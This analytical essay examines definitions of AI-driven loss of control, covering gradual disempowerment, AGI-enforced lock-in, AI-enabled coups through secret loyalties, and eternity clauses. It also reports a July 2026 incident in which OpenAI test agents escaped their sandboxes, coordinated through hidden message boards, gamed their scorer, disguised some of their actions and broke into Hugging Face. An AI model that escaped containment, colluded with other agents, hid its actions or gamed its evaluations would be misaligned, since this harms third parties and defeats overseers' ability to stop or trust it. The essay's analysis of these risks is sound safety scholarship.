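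The same can happen in culture. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now have better tools and wider audiences for their art but remain marginal in the countries around them. In politics, a relatively disempowered population might have less crime and better public services under politicians who no longer understand the laws they pass.

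Relative disempowerment helps show whether the argument rests on lost control or on its permanence. Kulveit and colleagues say the economic version would be an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards the ends it chose. That sounds like an objection to losing control in itself. But they say the cultural version is "not obviously bad in and of itself", though it would leave people less able to steer. They then worry that harmful ideas would spread unchecked, which makes steering valuable as a means of correction.

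Kulveit and colleagues' strongest conclusion, that gradual disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe, depends on the loss of influence being permanent. If people lived well and were certain to regain their influence after 30 years, they would have lost something, as they did under the 200-year caretaker, but the episode wouldn't be an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues also give permanence as one of their reasons for thinking the loss could lead to extinction. The process works through loss of control, but they rank it with the worst risks from AI because that loss would be permanent.

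The outcome definition doesn't apply to the rich society while its people are satisfied. The other two definitions depend on what those people could still do. Suppose L is the ability to redirect a large part of the economy within a few years.

If a legislature could order this and make companies obey, steering capacity is intact and neither definition applies, even if people direct only a small share today. If officials can't check the AI systems' work but the country is likely to train independent staff within 15 years, the society is misaligned under the current-control definition, but not under the irreversibility definition with T at 20 years and an affordable cost. If the government no longer needs its citizens and has no reason to pay for the training, the chance of recovery may fall below e, and both definitions would then apply.

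In a slow decline, the current-control definition would therefore usually apply first and the irreversibility definition later. The outcome definition might apply only when relative disempowerment became absolute, for example because AI companies had outbid people for land and energy. By then, people would have few ways left to respond.

The irreversibility definition can also fail if people apply it to one hand-over at a time. With e at 5%, each of the 50 hand-overs in the example would easily pass, because people could undo any one of them with a probability of at least 88%. But if the hand-overs protect each other and people need to undo them all, the chance of recovery is only 3%, so the society is misaligned. Fifty people reviewing one hand-over each could all correctly conclude that theirs was reversible, and none would detect the misalignment.

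## Permanent rule by a few people: lock-in without loss of human control

In gradual disempowerment, people lose their influence without anyone planning it. A small group could also make its own rule permanent on purpose, using AI systems that do exactly what it tells them. An auditor who compared the systems' behavior with their controllers' intentions would find no misalignment. Humans would still control AI, but everyone outside the group would have lost the power to replace it.

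### A constitution that machines enforce

Rulers have never been able to control the future for long, because they die, can't choose what the next generation will value, and need officials to carry out their laws. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, could remove these limits. The idea had little support before then. Holden Karnofsky listed it among the weakest parts of his own argument about the importance of this century in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes. He called his main discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy", and the notes by Riedel he linked to were informal.

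The philosopher William MacAskill summarises the fuller argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In his scenario, one state, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep a particular constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and makes enforcing it the AGI's goal. It then lets the AGI run the country, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. The robots also watch for anyone trying to build robots that would disobey.

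Next, the rulers keep the goal from drifting. They store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places. The AI systems that enforce the constitution will change as they learn, so the rulers regularly reload the original AGI and have it check whether the others still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

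Copies greatly reduce the chance of losing the goal if they fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten copies, each has a 1% chance of failing in any year, and the rulers replace failed copies from the intact ones. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01^10, so the chance of losing the goal over a million years is about one in a hundred trillion. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance each year that something destroys every copy, such as a fault in the copying program, the chance of losing the goal over the same period rises to about 63%.

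Exact copying also preserves mistakes. If the AGI misunderstood the constitution at the start, checking later systems against the original would preserve the misunderstanding. The rulers would be certain to lock in a constitution, but it might differ from the one they wrote.

### Deaths, defections and outside shocks

Many past regimes ended when a ruler died or when soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. A ruler with AGI could train a system to imitate him closely, or perhaps one day copy his own mind into a computer. MacAskill imagines Stalin doing this in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a government would have no successors with different values and no members with a reason to defect.

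The rulers might not need to suppress their subjects. Most new minds would probably be AI systems whose designers chose their preferences, and parents or governments might eventually choose children's preferences too. MacAskill therefore thinks that people under a future dictatorship are more likely to support it sincerely than to hate it in secret. If the rulers knew that nobody would ever rebel, they wouldn't need surveillance.

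Other regimes fell because of famine, invasion or new technology. Advanced AI could help rulers predict disasters and avoid blunders. New technology would no longer threaten their rule once people had discovered nearly everything. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and separate states could coexist indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks defence could gain this advantage once people settle other star systems, so whoever claimed a system first might keep it.

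Permanence is a demanding standard. A regime with a 1% chance of collapse each year has only about a 37% chance of surviving a century. For a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, a regime's yearly chance of collapse would have to be about one in 95,000. The rulers would have to remove nearly every cause of collapse, including causes nobody has thought of, and would have only a short record from which to judge whether they had succeeded.

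The rulers themselves could end the arrangement, as a dictator might if he reflected on his values and gave up power. MacAskill accepts this, but points out that a dictator needn't listen to opposing arguments and may have wanted power for cruel reasons. People may also become able to alter their own minds, which would let a zealot make his beliefs immune to evidence. A group of rulers is less predictable than one zealot, since its members may quarrel over questions that the constitution doesn't answer.

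### How a small group might take power

*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how such rule might begin. Someone planning a coup has always needed help from people who could refuse or expose the plot, but AI systems could do those people's work instead. A head of state might openly replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. Alternatively, someone with access to a system's training could give it a secret loyalty to themselves. Ordinary tests might miss this loyalty if it affected the system's behaviour only in particular circumstances. Once governments and armies relied on the system, that person could use it to seize power.

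Researchers have given language models hidden objectives that are hard to detect in normal use. This shows that a secret loyalty is technically plausible, although a model that hides an objective in a laboratory is far from being able to overthrow a government. Davidson and colleagues propose auditing AI systems for secret loyalties before deployment.

A coup would also test whether the AI was obedient. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that if AI systems conquered a country and then handed power to the person who had asked them to do it, this would be evidence that alignment worked. But the commenter also thought plotters would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it. People living under the new government might be unable to tell whether the AI systems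 obeyed the ruler or were only waiting to remove him.

The plotters could make their power permanent in stages. MacAskill describes leaders who can probably stay in power for 10 years and use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether their rule becomes permanent depends on how their risk of losing power changes from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10% per period, they have about a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which total 10,230 years, and they will eventually fall. If it starts at 10% but halves with each period, they have about an 81% chance of never falling.

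MacAskill concludes that the point of no return may come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. A government that needs to last only until that technology arrives can rely on familiar methods, such as censorship and rigged elections. People would therefore have the best chance of preventing permanent rule while the government still looked like an ordinary authoritarian one.

### Whose control?

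Permanent rule by a few people is a problem for any definition that counts humans as being in control whenever some humans are. Suppose twelve people command all of a country's AI systems and everyone else must obey. Only the twelve can notice where that society is heading, decide on a change and make it happen. By such a definition, the country is under firmer human control than most democracies, where officials and courts often frustrate a government's plans.

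The current-control definition can avoid this result, because steering capacity means people's collective ability. If L requires that a majority can replace the government, the country is below L from the first day. The irreversibility definition needs the same requirement, because it also includes the test S(t) < L. Even if the loss is permanent, the definition can't classify the country as misaligned unless the lost capacity belongs to people generally.

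Irreversibility helps to separate permanent rule from an ordinary dictatorship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twelve generals who depend on human soldiers have an 8% chance of losing power each year, and that an elected government always follows their fall. Their country has about an 81% chance of regaining steering capacity within 20 years. In a second country, obedient machines reduce the yearly chance to 0.1%, so the 20-year chance is about 2%. The current-control definition counts both countries as misaligned, but the irreversibility definition, with e at 5%, counts only the second.

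The irreversibility definition also covers rulers who could give up power but won't. MacAskill objects to calling a society locked in only when nobody can change it, because rulers who keep choosing the same arrangement are among the most important cases. His objection doesn't apply to this definition, which depends on how likely people are to regain capacity. A ruler's ability to restore elections doesn't make that more likely if he will certainly never use it.

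A population whose rulers have designed it to support them is harder to classify. If there were no police or surveillance, people could change their government as soon as they wanted to. The society would then not count as locked in under the usual test, which is whether a state of society would persist even if people came to want it changed. But steering capacity includes the ability to decide on a change, which the designers have removed. Whether the society counts as locked in should therefore depend on what people can come to want, as well as on what would happen if they wanted a change.

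### Entrenchment that people welcome

People sometimes want a political arrangement to be permanent. Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, was written in 1949, after the country's first democracy, the Weimar Republic, had given way to dictatorship. Article 79(3) forbids amendments that would affect human dignity, the division of the country into federal states, or the basic principles of a democratic and social federal state. No majority in parliament, however large, can lawfully remove these protections.

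Lawyers call such provisions eternity clauses, and they are common in new constitutions. Courts in countries such as India and Colombia have ruled that constitutions without one still have an unamendable core. Few people who value democracy would describe Article 79(3) as a loss of control. But if L were the power to amend any part of the constitution, Germans would have been below L since 1949 and would have little chance of reaching it in the next 20 years. With L set there, an AI-enforced version of the same clause would make a society misaligned under both the current-control and the irreversibility definitions.

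If misalignment required a loss that was both irreversible and bad, the definition would exclude Article 79(3), but everyone who used it would have to agree on what is bad. Liberals and religious conservatives could agree about how hard a constitution was to change and still disagree about whether the society was misaligned. Defining misalignment by people's ability to steer was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid such disputes.

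The rulers would also say that their constitution is good. MacAskill observes that leaving values open to change can seem reckless to the people who hold them. Liberals and fascists each have reason to fear that the other will take over later. If a definition exempted every entrenchment whose supporters thought it good, it would exempt nearly all of them.

### Protecting the means of correction

A more promising reply is that Article 79(3) protects the means by which people correct their mistakes. A parliament can reverse a tax increase, but abolishing elections may end every later choice. Forbidding a parliament to abolish elections can therefore leave people with more options over time.

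Suppose that a parliament sits for four years and that each new parliament has a 2% chance of abolishing elections for good (the numbers are invented). The country then has about a 60% chance of still holding elections after a century. An eternity clause that cuts the risk per parliament to 0.5% raises that chance to about 88%. We can prefer the clause without deciding which party should win any election, which fits the option-value argument for keeping control.

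On this reply, L should be the power to change course and to keep that power, rather than the power to change everything. Germans then have steering capacity partly because of Article 79(3), and the definition needs no extra test for badness. An unamendable limit on how long a president may serve also helps preserve that power. By contrast, some constitutions written after conflicts contain unamendable amnesties that protect former leaders from prosecution, which don't help anyone correct a mistake.

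But the reply doesn't explain everything that people welcome. The reason for protecting human dignity is partly political, since a government that can torture its critics is hard to replace. Yet most people also want to protect a prisoner who will never vote or protest, though this does little for anyone's ability to steer. The legal scholars Witkowski and Serowaniec describe some eternity clauses that protect universal values, such as democracy and inalienable rights, and others that protect features of a particular state, such as federalism or the role of religion. A clause that makes one religion official forever might be popular, but it prevents people from changing the official religion if they change their minds.

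People would also disagree about what counts as a means of correction. Some would include private property, because newspapers and opposition parties need money that the government doesn't control. Others would say that great private wealth lets a few people prevent correction. A regime might defend mass surveillance as protection for its elections. So we still have to make a value judgement, but a narrower one. People who disagree about taxes and religion can often agree that they need honest elections to settle those disagreements.

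Article 79(3) is also easier to escape than its nickname suggests. It limits changes to the existing constitution, but many constitutional lawyers hold that it can't bind a people adopting a new one. Article 146 of the Basic Law provides for a new constitution freely adopted by the German people. Human judges interpret the clause, and they can respond to arguments that its drafters never considered. Relying on judges also makes the clause a weaker defence, since a party that captured the courts might evade it. Scholars have asked whether such a clause could have prevented the decline of constitutional government in Hungary.

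An AGI that enforced the same words would be harder both to evade and to correct. Suppose it guaranteed elections to "all citizens", and people later concluded that some digital minds should vote. If the AGI understood "citizens" as its designers had in the first year, no election could extend the vote to them. Protecting the means of correction is a good reason for entrenchment only if people can also change the protection. For example, the rules could allow a change after large majorities had approved it in three separate decades. A temporary majority then couldn't abolish elections, but the first draft wouldn't be permanent.

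### Is permanence all or nothing?

Definitions of lock-in usually involve matters of degree, even though they sound absolute. Under one definition collected in *What is lock-in*, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Under a narrower definition from Riedel, values are locked in if a single AGI authority controls the world and its values never change. *AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature as becoming locked in when notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome falls significantly. Under this definition, the feature can keep changing after lock-in, provided that its eventual form has become much more predictable.

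MacAskill says that no sharp line separates lock-in from other lasting effects, because "notable" and "significantly" have no exact meaning. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have gone another way, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and that change how good we should expect the future to be. For example, the liberal values of the US Constitution's framers have survived for about 250 years in modified but recognisable form, and MacAskill thinks AGI-based institutions could preserve them for much longer.

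Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) examines permanent but partial losses. It argues against Bostrom's Maxipok rule, under which people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Suppose terrorists with biological weapons have a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century, and a strong world government could reduce that chance to zero. The government would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the future permanently 5% less valuable.

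Forethought separates a policy's effect on the chance of catastrophe from its effect on the future if no catastrophe happens:

Total effect = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript x marks the policy and b marks doing nothing. Suppose K_b is 100. The world government prevents a 1% risk of extinction, which adds 0.01 × 100 = 1, but it also lowers the value of the future by 5, which subtracts 1 × 5 = 5. The net effect is −4, yet the government is still the better choice under Maxipok because the loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. The two options would be equally good if the risk of extinction without the government were 5%.

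Maxipok would make sense if nearly every possible future were either very good or close to worthless, since small lasting losses would then be rare. One argument that futures do divide this way is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually reach the best form of society. Forethought replies that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it to keep from changing his mind. Different groups might also control different parts of space, with some using theirs well and others badly, which would make the future as a whole partly good.

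No political arrangement has proved permanent so far, so a sceptic may doubt that any can. MacAskill answers that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles. This comparison isn't evidence that history will settle. The evidence has to come from the specific ways AI could prevent death, rebellion and invasion, and nobody has seen these work. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, but that judgement concerns technologies that don't yet exist.

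Even if every regime eventually falls, a long one can do great harm. With T at 20 years and e at 5%, as before, a society under a dictatorship with a recovery rate of 0.2% a year is misaligned. At 0.3% a year, the chance of recovery within 20 years is nearly 6%, so the society isn't misaligned, although the dictatorship will last 333 years on average. A test that required the loss to be strictly permanent would classify neither society as misaligned.

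Choosing a different T or e would move this line, but the problem would remain. A measure of harm can avoid it by multiplying how much people lose each year by how long the loss is likely to last. If all years count equally, losing 5% of a good future for 10,000 years is as bad as losing all of it for 500 years. This measure would give the two dictatorships similar scores, because they would do similar harm each year and last 500 and 333 years on average. People would still have to estimate a recovery rate, and small errors would matter, because a rate of 0.1% instead of 0.2% adds 500 years on average.

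Forethought ends by recommending that people avoid harmful lock-in and improve any lock-in that does happen. This is sensible policy advice, but following it requires judging whether each arrangement is good, and a definition of misalignment based on steering capacity was meant to avoid that judgment.

### Which of these count as misalignment

Under the outcome definition, a country ruled by twelve people and the AI systems that obey them is misaligned if most people don't get what they want. It stops being misaligned if the rulers design a population that wants whatever they provide. If L requires that a majority can change its government, the country is misaligned in both cases under the current-control definition. It is also misaligned under the irreversibility definition if the rulers are unlikely to fall or step down within the period T. If L requires only that some humans can direct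 the AI systems, the country is not misaligned under either the current-control or the irreversibility definition, however long the rule lasts.

Article 79(3) doesn't produce misalignment under either control-based definition if L is the power to change course and keep that power. An unamendable amnesty usually doesn't either. It prevents one kind of correction, but people can still replace their government and change most of its policies. An AGI that enforced every detail of even an admirable constitution could take society below L, because people couldn't act on anything they learned later.

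The strong world government is harder to classify because its 5% loss of value could have different causes. If people could still vote the government out and reduce its powers, the society would not be misaligned under either control-based definition. If AI systems prevented them from doing so, it would be misaligned under both, even though the government had removed a real risk of extinction. Someone who supported the government for that reason would have to accept that a misaligned society can be the better choice. If the risk of extinction without the government were 10%, the expected value of the future would be 90, compared with 95 under the government.

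## The July 2026 break-in by AI agents: a loss of control that was reversed

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of some of its AI agents for less than two weeks. During that time, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private material. Nobody can undo the copying, but OpenAI regained control of the agents. The case therefore involved irreversible harm without an irreversible loss of control, and the two are easy to confuse. By contrast, a ruler who locked in a constitution could keep control from everyone else for centuries.

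### From an impossible task to a break-in

OpenAI described the events in a technical report in August 2026. The company had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The tests ran in sandboxes, computing environments meant to have no open connection to the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the trouble was caused by a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

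The behaviour began two months earlier. On May 8, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required internet access, which it was not allowed to use. It tried to get around the restriction and failed, but left a file in a software service that many agents shared. Within days, other agents were leaving each other notes there. By May 26 some had reached the internet, and around then an OpenAI team saw the notes and the forbidden access.

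A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. Staff traced it to agents in a security test, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity made the shared service fail, and OpenAI then discovered that the agents had taken it over. OpenAI switched the service off, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating. A day after testing resumed, agents had built a new message board.

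The *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems, covers the days that followed. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

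Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, so they worked together on ways to trick the program that scored them. Some risked their own scores on experiments to get information for the group. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never included the check that the agents were trying to get around.

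Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained login credentials and copied four private code repositories. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons METR doesn't know. OpenAI still hadn't noticed the attack by then. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. On July 19 OpenAI received an alarm that agents in other tests were breaking into its own systems, and a day later it connected them to the attack on Hugging Face.

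OpenAI stopped the security test and began cutting off the agents' network access. By July 23 it had shut down all work using that family of models. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it, and on July 29 it found and shut down one more version. It allowed work with its models to restart only case by case, under tighter limits.

METR's evidence has gaps. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its actions. OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report, although METR says it noted every removal that mattered to its conclusions. The investigators didn't check OpenAI's separate account.

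### Permanent damage and temporary loss of control

Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials so the agents could no longer use the old ones, but it can't undo the copying of information. One agent put part of a private dataset into a public one, and even if someone deletes the public copy, nobody can be sure who has read it. That damage is permanent, though it may be small. OpenAI could still stop the agents, rebuild its systems and change how it ran later tests.

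The dam in Hells Canyon would also have caused permanent damage without permanently removing people's ability to correct their decisions. Under a good caretaker whom nobody can dismiss, people permanently lose that ability but suffer no permanent damage. The two can therefore occur separately.

Damage can also lead to a loss of control. On July 19, agents running on a different model found security material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain high-level access to OpenAI's systems. If agents had instead copied a model to computers that OpenAI couldn't reach, the damage would have been permanent, and OpenAI might also have permanently lost the ability to switch the model off.

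Stix and colleagues make a similar distinction in their *Loss of Control Playbook*. They compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway, without having to stand the fallen ones back up. By that test, the July break-in wasn't very persistent, even though the copied files will never be secret again.

### How complete was the recovery?

OpenAI had apparently dealt with the problem once already, on July 5. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, explains that this kind of recovery can fail if people contain an escaped AI system but relax the containment before removing the threat, because the original conditions then return. OpenAI had repaired the shared service, but the research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. When testing resumed, agents running on that model found another way to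 communicate.

The irreversibility definition counts any rise in steering capacity back above L within the period T as a recovery, even if it lasts only two days. Requiring capacity to stay above L for a stated time, such as a year, would fix this flaw. By that standard, OpenAI hadn't regained control on July 5, and its actions in late July were a recovery only if control lasted.

The speed of the recovery is also weak evidence of what would happen with more capable agents. The attack ended because the agents' runs stopped, a week before OpenAI understood what had happened. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without AI gaining it, since disruption is enough. In July the agents disrupted two companies but didn't keep themselves running, so OpenAI never had to stop agents that could survive a shutdown. Cotra, one of the investigators, said that in her personal view the attack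 was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one people get.

### What official definitions say about regaining control

Whether the break-in was a loss of control depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both include the difficulty of regaining control in their definitions, but the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI doesn't. The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with EU law, which the European Commission released in July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Stix and colleagues use three grades of loss of control instead of a single threshold.

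| Definition | Wording on control or its recovery | Does it cover the July break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" | no, if stopping the agents was affordable |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | "no clear path to regaining control" | probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | yes, on a broad reading |
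| Stix and colleagues, deviation | "relatively easy to contain" | yes, unless the damage was very large |
| Stix and colleagues, bounded loss | "difficult, but possible, to contain" | only if the damage was very large |
| Stix and colleagues, strict loss | "impossible to contain" | no |

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report also used the phrase "no clear path", so the new edition changed the test. Suppose people could stop an escaped AI system only by shutting down a continent's power grid for a month. They would have a clear path to regaining control, but an extremely costly one, so only the newer wording covers the case. The irreversibility definition is closer to the newer wording because the definition includes a cost limit.

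The 2026 edition, published in February, concluded that current AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because agents couldn't yet work independently for long enough or combine the necessary abilities in real settings. Five months later, agents hid some of their actions, broke into real systems and coordinated for days. This weakens the report's assessment of what agents can do, but it doesn't show a loss of control in the report's sense, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down.

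Under the EU Code's wording, a brief failure to direct agents reliably could count as a loss of control. Stix and colleagues argue against reading it so broadly, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, with significant effects on the EU market. Irreversibility can shorten the deadline for reporting an incident, but it isn't a condition for reporting one. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

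Stix and colleagues set the upper limit for deviations at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, based on a US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. If the July break-in caused less damage than that, it falls into the same grade as their example of a shopping agent that bought something without asking its user, even though OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. A scale based on damage can't separate the two cases if both fall below the limit, even if one came much closer to disaster. Stix and colleagues do accept that some deviations may be warnings of worse events.

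Gruetzemacher divides the Safety Report's definition into two cases. If regaining control would be extremely costly, people need a plan for responding. If it would be impossible, they can only prevent the loss of control. Preparation can sometimes make recovery possible where it otherwise wouldn't be. For example, power stations could have physical shutdown controls that no software can override. Gruetzemacher also wants people to judge a recovery partly by whether it preserves humanity's "strategic optionality", which is close to the option-value argument for keeping control.

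### Low influence and permanent loss

The July break-in shows why Sienicki and Sienicki, in their October 2026 paper, distinguish people's present influence from their chance of avoiding its permanent loss. For several days OpenAI had little influence over its agents, but it probably had a good chance of regaining it. By contrast, a government about to give AI systems irrevocable command of its army has full influence today but a high chance of losing it permanently.

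They add that a temporary interruption of control isn't disempowerment. Failure to recover control by a certain date also doesn't prove that the loss is permanent, so researchers who measure recovery by a date should report only whether control was recovered by then. By that standard, "irreversibility" is too strong a name for the definition.

Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging safety by the chance of recovery alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents escape control 100 times in a decade and people can recover from all but one of these escapes. If better security prevented 90 of the recoverable escapes, the share that people can't recover from would rise from 1% to 10%, even though there would be no more of them and far fewer escapes overall.

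### A combined measure

Comparing a deep, short loss of control with a shallow, lasting one requires a measure that combines size and duration. Suppose people lose a share s of their steering capacity at once and regain all of it at a constant recovery rate k. After t years, the chance that they haven't yet recovered is exp(−kt). If control in later years counts for less, at a discount rate d, a loss t years from now has a weight of exp(−dt). Adding up the expected loss over all future years gives

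Expected loss = s / (k + d).

The unit is a control-year, the loss of all steering capacity for one year. Recovery takes 1/k years on average, so k is 10 when the average is a tenth of a year. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Loss of steering capacity | Recovery rate | Expected loss without discounting | Expected loss at a 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 a year | 0.08 | 0.08 |
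| 80% | 10% a year | 8 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 1% a year | 20 | 6.7 |
| 20% | zero | unlimited | 10 |

Without discounting, losing 20% with a 1% yearly chance of recovery is 250 times as bad as losing 80% for about a tenth of a year. If the loss is permanent, k is zero and the expected loss is s/d, which has no upper limit when d is also zero. At a 2% discount rate, however, losing 20% permanently is only 1.5 times as bad as losing it with a 1% yearly chance of recovery.

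Heavy discounting brings the result closer to a measure of present control, as it does with Turner and colleagues' measure of power. The expected loss is close to s/d when d is much larger than k, and close to s/k when d is much smaller.

People rarely know the recovery rate, and averaging their guesses can be badly misleading. Suppose they have lost 20% of their steering capacity. There is a 90% chance that the recovery rate is 10 a year and a 10% chance that it is only 1% a year. Without discounting, the expected loss is

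0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 20 ≈ 2.02.

Averaging the two recovery rates first would give about 0.02, roughly 90 times too low. Nearly all of the expected loss comes from the less likely case, in which control returns slowly.

The same applies to near misses. From July 8 to July 20 is 12 days, or about 0.033 years. If OpenAI had no control over the agents in that period, it lost about 0.033 control-years, counting only its control over those agents. If there had also been a 1% chance that the agents would escape permanently, the expected loss from that chance, at a 2% discount rate, would have been 0.01 × 1/0.02 = 0.5 control-years, about 15 times the loss that occurred. Nobody knows the true chance, but judging the incident only by how it ended would treat that chance as zero.

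### What the measure can't settle

Choosing a discount rate is partly a moral choice. At 2% a year, people's control over their society 35 years from now counts about half as much as their control today. Someone who thinks each generation has an equal claim to govern itself would reject discounting, but would then have to treat any permanent loss, however small, as unlimited.

The share of control lost is just as hard to choose. The July figure is for one company's control over its agents, so it can't be added to figures for a country or for humanity. The formula also treats losing 80% of control for one year as equal to losing 20% for four years. But people who have lost 80% may be unable to organise a recovery, so the size of a loss can affect the recovery rate.

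That rate may also fall over time, as it would if people were losing their skills. Suppose people lose 80% of their steering capacity, and the recovery rate starts at 10% a year but shrinks by a tenth each year. They then have about a 39% chance of never recovering. At a 2% discount rate, the expected loss is about 19 control-years, compared with 6.7 from the formula with a constant 10% rate.

The measure leaves out permanent damage. If AI agents shut down a hospital for a month and patients died, it would count only the month without control. To add the deaths, someone would have to decide how many control-years a life is worth.

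The measure also counts every loss of control as bad. If a flawless caretaker took all control for 200 years, the undiscounted loss would be 200 control-years, even if people had nothing left to learn. An instrumentalist would say they had lost nothing. The measure also has no threshold, so it can rank losses but can't determine which are misalignment.

### Was this misalignment?

The agents were misaligned in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It is less clear that this was structural misalignment, because many of the agents shared the aim of tricking the scorer. METR found that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their tasks. But together they did things that none of them could have done alone, so examining one agent would have shown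 only part of the danger.

The outcome definition applies, since neither company got what it wanted. Whether the other two apply depends on L and T. If L is OpenAI's ability to notice and stop a dangerous group of its own agents within a few days, the current-control definition applies until at least July 20. With the same L, the irreversibility definition doesn't apply if T is a year and OpenAI was likely to regain that ability by then. If T is one week, it may apply on July 11, because OpenAI didn't understand what was happening until nine days later. A period suitable for judging a society's institutions can be far too long for a computer network. If L is humanity's general ability to steer, neither control-based definition ever applies.

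A definition of structural misalignment can reasonably leave out a short loss of control at one company, as long as nobody concludes that the agents were safe or that the company needn't act. Nobody should have to wait until humans are unlikely to regain control before stopping the training of a dangerous model.

Repeated losses are a more serious problem for the irreversibility definition. If similar incidents happened every month and each lasted 12 days, the company would lack control about 40% of the time, but the definition would never apply because each loss would be easy to reverse. Over a year, the combined measure would total about 0.4 control-years, the same as if the company had lost 40% of its control for the whole year. The irreversibility definition would apply if it counted only recoveries that lasted a year, because the company would never stay in control that long.
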